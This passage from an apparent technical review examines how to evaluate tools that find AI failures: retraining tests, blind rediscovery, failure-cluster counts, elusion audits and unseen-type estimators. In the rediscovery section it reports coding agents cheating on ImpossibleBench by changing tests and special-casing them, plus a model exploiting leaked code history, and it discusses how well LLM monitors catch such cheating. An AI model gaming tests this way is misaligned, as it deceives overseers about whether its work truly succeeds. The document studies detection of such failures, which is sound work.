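| Swap the preferred and rejected answers | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Swapping the answers in the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, but swapping them in random pairs reduced harmful answers by 35%, so part of the improvement did not come from finding the right data. Removing pairs is the cleaner test, because removing random pairs made little difference. Removal also left the model's score on a mathematics test unchanged, whereas swapping lowered it from 72.5% to about 68%.

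Retraining confirmed that the selected data contributed to the behaviour. This evidence is particularly useful because nobody had implanted the behaviour, unlike the behaviours in most model organisms. But each test required repeating the whole training stage, so the researchers tested only one of the behaviours they had found, in one family of models. Few other developers publish the data that outsiders would need to repeat the test. People also had to interpret the clusters, and retraining cannot show whether they overlooked a worse one.

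### Rediscovering known incidents

Evaluators can also run a tool on the records of a past incident and check whether reviewers who don't know about the incident find the fault. This is more realistic than planting a fault, and the evaluators still know what the reviewers should find.

Zhong and colleagues report a blind rediscovery of this kind. The first evaluation of iQuest-Coder had accidentally given the model access to future versions of the code, including the correct fixes. Commands that list a project's history made up 79 of the model's 4,006 actions, but they formed a distinct cluster on the map. On ImpossibleBench, the researchers read 12 actions and found several ways of cheating, including changing the tests and writing code that treated the tests as a special case.

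The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and the paper doesn't explain how they stayed blind. Two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. A stricter test would use outside reviewers and mix records of past incidents with records in which nobody has found a fault. The evaluators could then count false reports as well as rediscoveries.

Even a strict test leaves out the incidents that everybody missed.

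A confirmed discovery should also be useful afterwards. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope to the instructions of language models that monitor agents. The AUROC of a weak monitor, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But the recall of a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86% to 58% at a false positive rate of 5%, perhaps because it looked mainly for cheating like the examples and missed other kinds. Developers should therefore retest a monitor after adding examples.

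### Do more clusters mean better coverage?

Confirming discoveries one at a time doesn't show how many faults remain. Some researchers use the number of failure clusters as evidence of coverage. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes questions with checkable answers and searches for ones a language model gets wrong. It alternates between trying new topics and writing variations on questions the model has already failed. It then clusters the failures and has a language model describe each cluster.

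ProbeLLM found more clusters than ordinary benchmarks did for all four models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, it found 19 and the benchmarks found 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM reveals a broader range of failures.

The clusters ProbeLLM found seem sound. Five annotators were each shown sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. However, these checks don't measure coverage, because they leave out any clusters ProbeLLM missed.

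Across 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864). Huang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the count measures the diversity of failures. A simpler explanation is that every model was asked the same number of questions, so models with higher error rates had more failures to cluster. The table's failure counts for the four models are estimates, calculated by multiplying each model's average error rate by 500 questions.

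| Model | Error rate | Estimated failures | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 400 | 19 | 21 |
| Ministral-14B | 65% | 325 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 293 | 11 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 209 | 10 | 21 |

Weak and strong models both have roughly one cluster for every 20 failures. This fits the simpler explanation, and comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would test that explanation.

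The number of failures can't explain the difference between ProbeLLM and the benchmarks, since both supplied about 240 clustered failures for Llama. ProbeLLM's search method might explain part of it. When ProbeLLM finds a failure, it often writes close variations on the same question, and these can form a small, dense cluster. The benchmarks' questions weren't written as variations on one another, so their failures may form fewer and looser clusters even if they are just as diverse.

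The count also depends on how finely the algorithm divides the failures. Huang and colleagues repeated the clustering with many settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting. On average, these pairs stayed together under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They call this robust, though at the lower end nearly half of the settings separated a typical pair or left one of them out.

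Between 32% and 50% of the failures ProbeLLM found belonged to no cluster, so a count of clusters leaves them out. Some of these may be flawed questions or isolated slips, but others may be the only examples of a rare type of failure.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes a final count of failure types from a discovery curve, which shows how the count grows as researchers examine more failures. A discovery curve for Llama's failures would be better evidence of coverage than the count of 19 clusters, though it would have the same limits as the saturation curve for agents' communication failures.

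### Auditing the records that nobody flagged

The most direct way to estimate what a detector missed is to read a random sample of the records it didn't flag. Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which an elusion test estimates from a random sample.

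Finding nothing in the sample does not mean that nothing is there. If a share q of the unflagged records are failures, a random sample of n records contains none with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

With n = 3,000 and q = 0.1%, this probability is about 5%. Finding no failures in 3,000 records therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A million records could still contain up to about 1,000 failures. The upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/n.

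The evaluator can turn elusion into an estimate of recall:

recall = F / (F + qU)

The first detector in the prevalence example found 90 true cases (F) and left 949,915 records unflagged (U). If an audit of 3,000 unflagged records finds nothing, the detector could have missed anywhere from 0 to about 950 cases, so its recall could be between 9% and 100%. It actually missed ten, and the audit had only a 3% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require auditing about 246,000 records, roughly a quarter of those the detector was supposed to save people from reviewing.

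Finding one failure in the sample would also leave the number of missed cases uncertain. The best estimate would be 317, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to about 1,760.

Audits can thus show that a detector misses a lot, but they are poor at showing that it misses almost nothing, even with a standard sample size. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, document reviewers developed an odd fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence. For 949,915 records, that margin is about 19,000 records, which is far too wide when the true cases number in the hundreds.

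These calculations rest on three assumptions:

- The sample is random. Reading only the records just below the alarm threshold tells the evaluator little about the rest. It is possible to sample some records more heavily and correct for this afterwards, but this helps only if the missed failures are in the part that gets more attention. An unfamiliar failure may have a very ordinary score.
- The reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If reviewers notice only half of them, finding none in 3,000 records supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.
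- The evaluator chose the sample size in advance and tests once.

Document reviewers often break the last of these. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common routine in which reviewers stop if a sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise, they use the sample as training data, continue the review and test again later. Repeating the test until it succeeds makes reviewers more likely to stop because of a lucky sample. With an elusion of 0.1%, a single sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents. If ten rounds of review barely reduce the elusion, the chance that at least one of the ten samples contains none is about 40%.

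### Estimating how many types of failure remain

An audit estimates how many failures a detector missed, but a developer may care more about how many types of failure are still unknown. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many of an island's species they haven't yet seen.

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is a new species is T/n, where T is the number of species that have appeared exactly once in n observations. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that this estimate is accurate for large n, even if the number of species is infinite. The proof assumes that every observation comes from the same probability distribution.

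Suppose an audit of agent trajectories yields 200 failures of 30 types. Twelve types occur once, six occur twice and the rest occur more often. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is then about 12/200, or 6%.

A related method estimates the number of unseen types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies to language models an estimator that Chao introduced in 1984. With f₁ types seen once and f₂ types seen twice, it puts the number of unseen types at

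f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example this is 144/12 = 12 unseen types, for a total of 42. The estimate tends to be too low, so there are probably at least 12 unseen types.

Both estimates apply only to the process that produced the sample. Estimates from an audit of coding tasks can't be used to predict how many new failures the agents would have in banking. They also don't work on the output of a tool that deliberately looks for failures, because such a tool changes the probabilities as it searches. ProbeLLM's clusters are also unsuitable because its clustering algorithm doesn't recognise a type with a single example. Such a type ends up among the unclustered failures, so an estimate based on the clusters would put the number of unseen types at zero.

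The simplest capture-recapture estimate compares two separate searches. Suppose one search finds 20 types of failure, another finds 10, and two types appear in both. The second search found a tenth of the types that the first one found. If it also found a tenth of all types, there are about 100 in total. A small overlap therefore suggests that both searches missed many types.

Huang and colleagues report as a strength that ProbeLLM's clusters overlapped little with those from the benchmarks. The small overlap shows that ProbeLLM found new types of failure, but it may also mean that many others remain unfound. We can't properly estimate how many from the overlap because the two searches weren't independent. ProbeLLM starts from benchmark questions and is designed to then move to other topics, which could make the overlap smaller than it would be by chance.

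All these methods require a rule for deciding when two failures are of the same type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) makes that rule explicit. In one of its experiments, a failure counts as new if its description isn't similar enough to that of any earlier failure. The method gives an upper limit on the probability of meeting a new type of failure. The limit stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop whenever it is low enough, without the bias that comes from repeating an elusion test. But the limit depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same type. Lowering that threshold produces fewer new types and therefore a lower limit.

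These estimates don't measure harm. A failure type that makes up one in 10,000 failures hardly affects the probability of seeing something new, but it may be the one that deletes a customer's records.

### Benchmarks grouped by scenario

Röchner and colleagues would keep labelled benchmarks but stop averaging results over unrelated applications. Their trivial Quantiles rule did as well as modern detectors when results were averaged this way. They propose comparing detectors within scenarios, which are groups of applications with the same technical requirements. These include the type of data, the kind and rarity of the anomalies, how quickly the detector must respond, and whether false alarms or missed cases matter more.

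They give three examples:

| Scenario | Applications | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in real time | Self-driving cars, power grids | Fast processing |
| Varied novelties in stored data | Checking medical databases, astronomy | Finding many different causes |
| Anomalies that an opponent hides | Financial fraud, network intrusion | High precision |

Detection delay would be a natural measure for the first of these scenarios and is irrelevant to the second.

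Röchner and colleagues also want some benchmarks to reward diversity and severity, which AUROC and AUPRC ignore. Suppose two detectors each pick 20 records from a medical database for an expert to check. One finds 15 errors, all minor and all from the same faulty form. The other finds eight errors with six different causes, including two wrong diagnoses. The first detector has a precision at 20 of 75% and the second only 40%, but the second is more useful to someone repairing the database. They suggest adapting measures of diversity from research on recommender systems, which try to avoid repeatedly showing a user the same kind of item.

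The most obvious drawback is fragmentation. If each scenario has one value for each of the eight properties on Röchner and colleagues' provisional list, there are 9,720 possible scenarios. To limit the number, they would create a scenario only if it covers a minimum number of applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike. They accept that comparisons across the whole field would become harder, but argue that comparisons between similar applications are more meaningful.

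Smaller collections also make rankings less reliable. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets for a stable ranking, but dividing the 57 in *ADBench* among three scenarios would leave 19 each. Detectors may rank more consistently on similar datasets, which would reduce the number needed, but that would need testing. Very rare anomalies also make evaluation harder, because a random subset of a dataset may miss an entire type. Röchner and colleagues recommend resampling and confidence intervals, but say that reliable evaluation with few anomalies remains an open problem.

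Having many objectives also lets researchers more easily pick one on which their own method wins. Röchner and colleagues reply that the scenario should determine the objective, and that researchers only have to agree on an objective within each scenario. This would work if researchers settled the objectives before anyone ran a detector.

The proposal is harder to apply when the anomalies are unknown. Part of defining a scenario is specifying whether anomalies are isolated, clustered or unusual only compared with their neighbours, which someone looking for a new kind of failure can't know beforehand. Measuring diversity and severity also requires extra labels, because an expert has to decide which anomalies share a cause and how much harm each would do. These labels take more work than marking a record as normal or anomalous, but they are closer to what the user wants to know.
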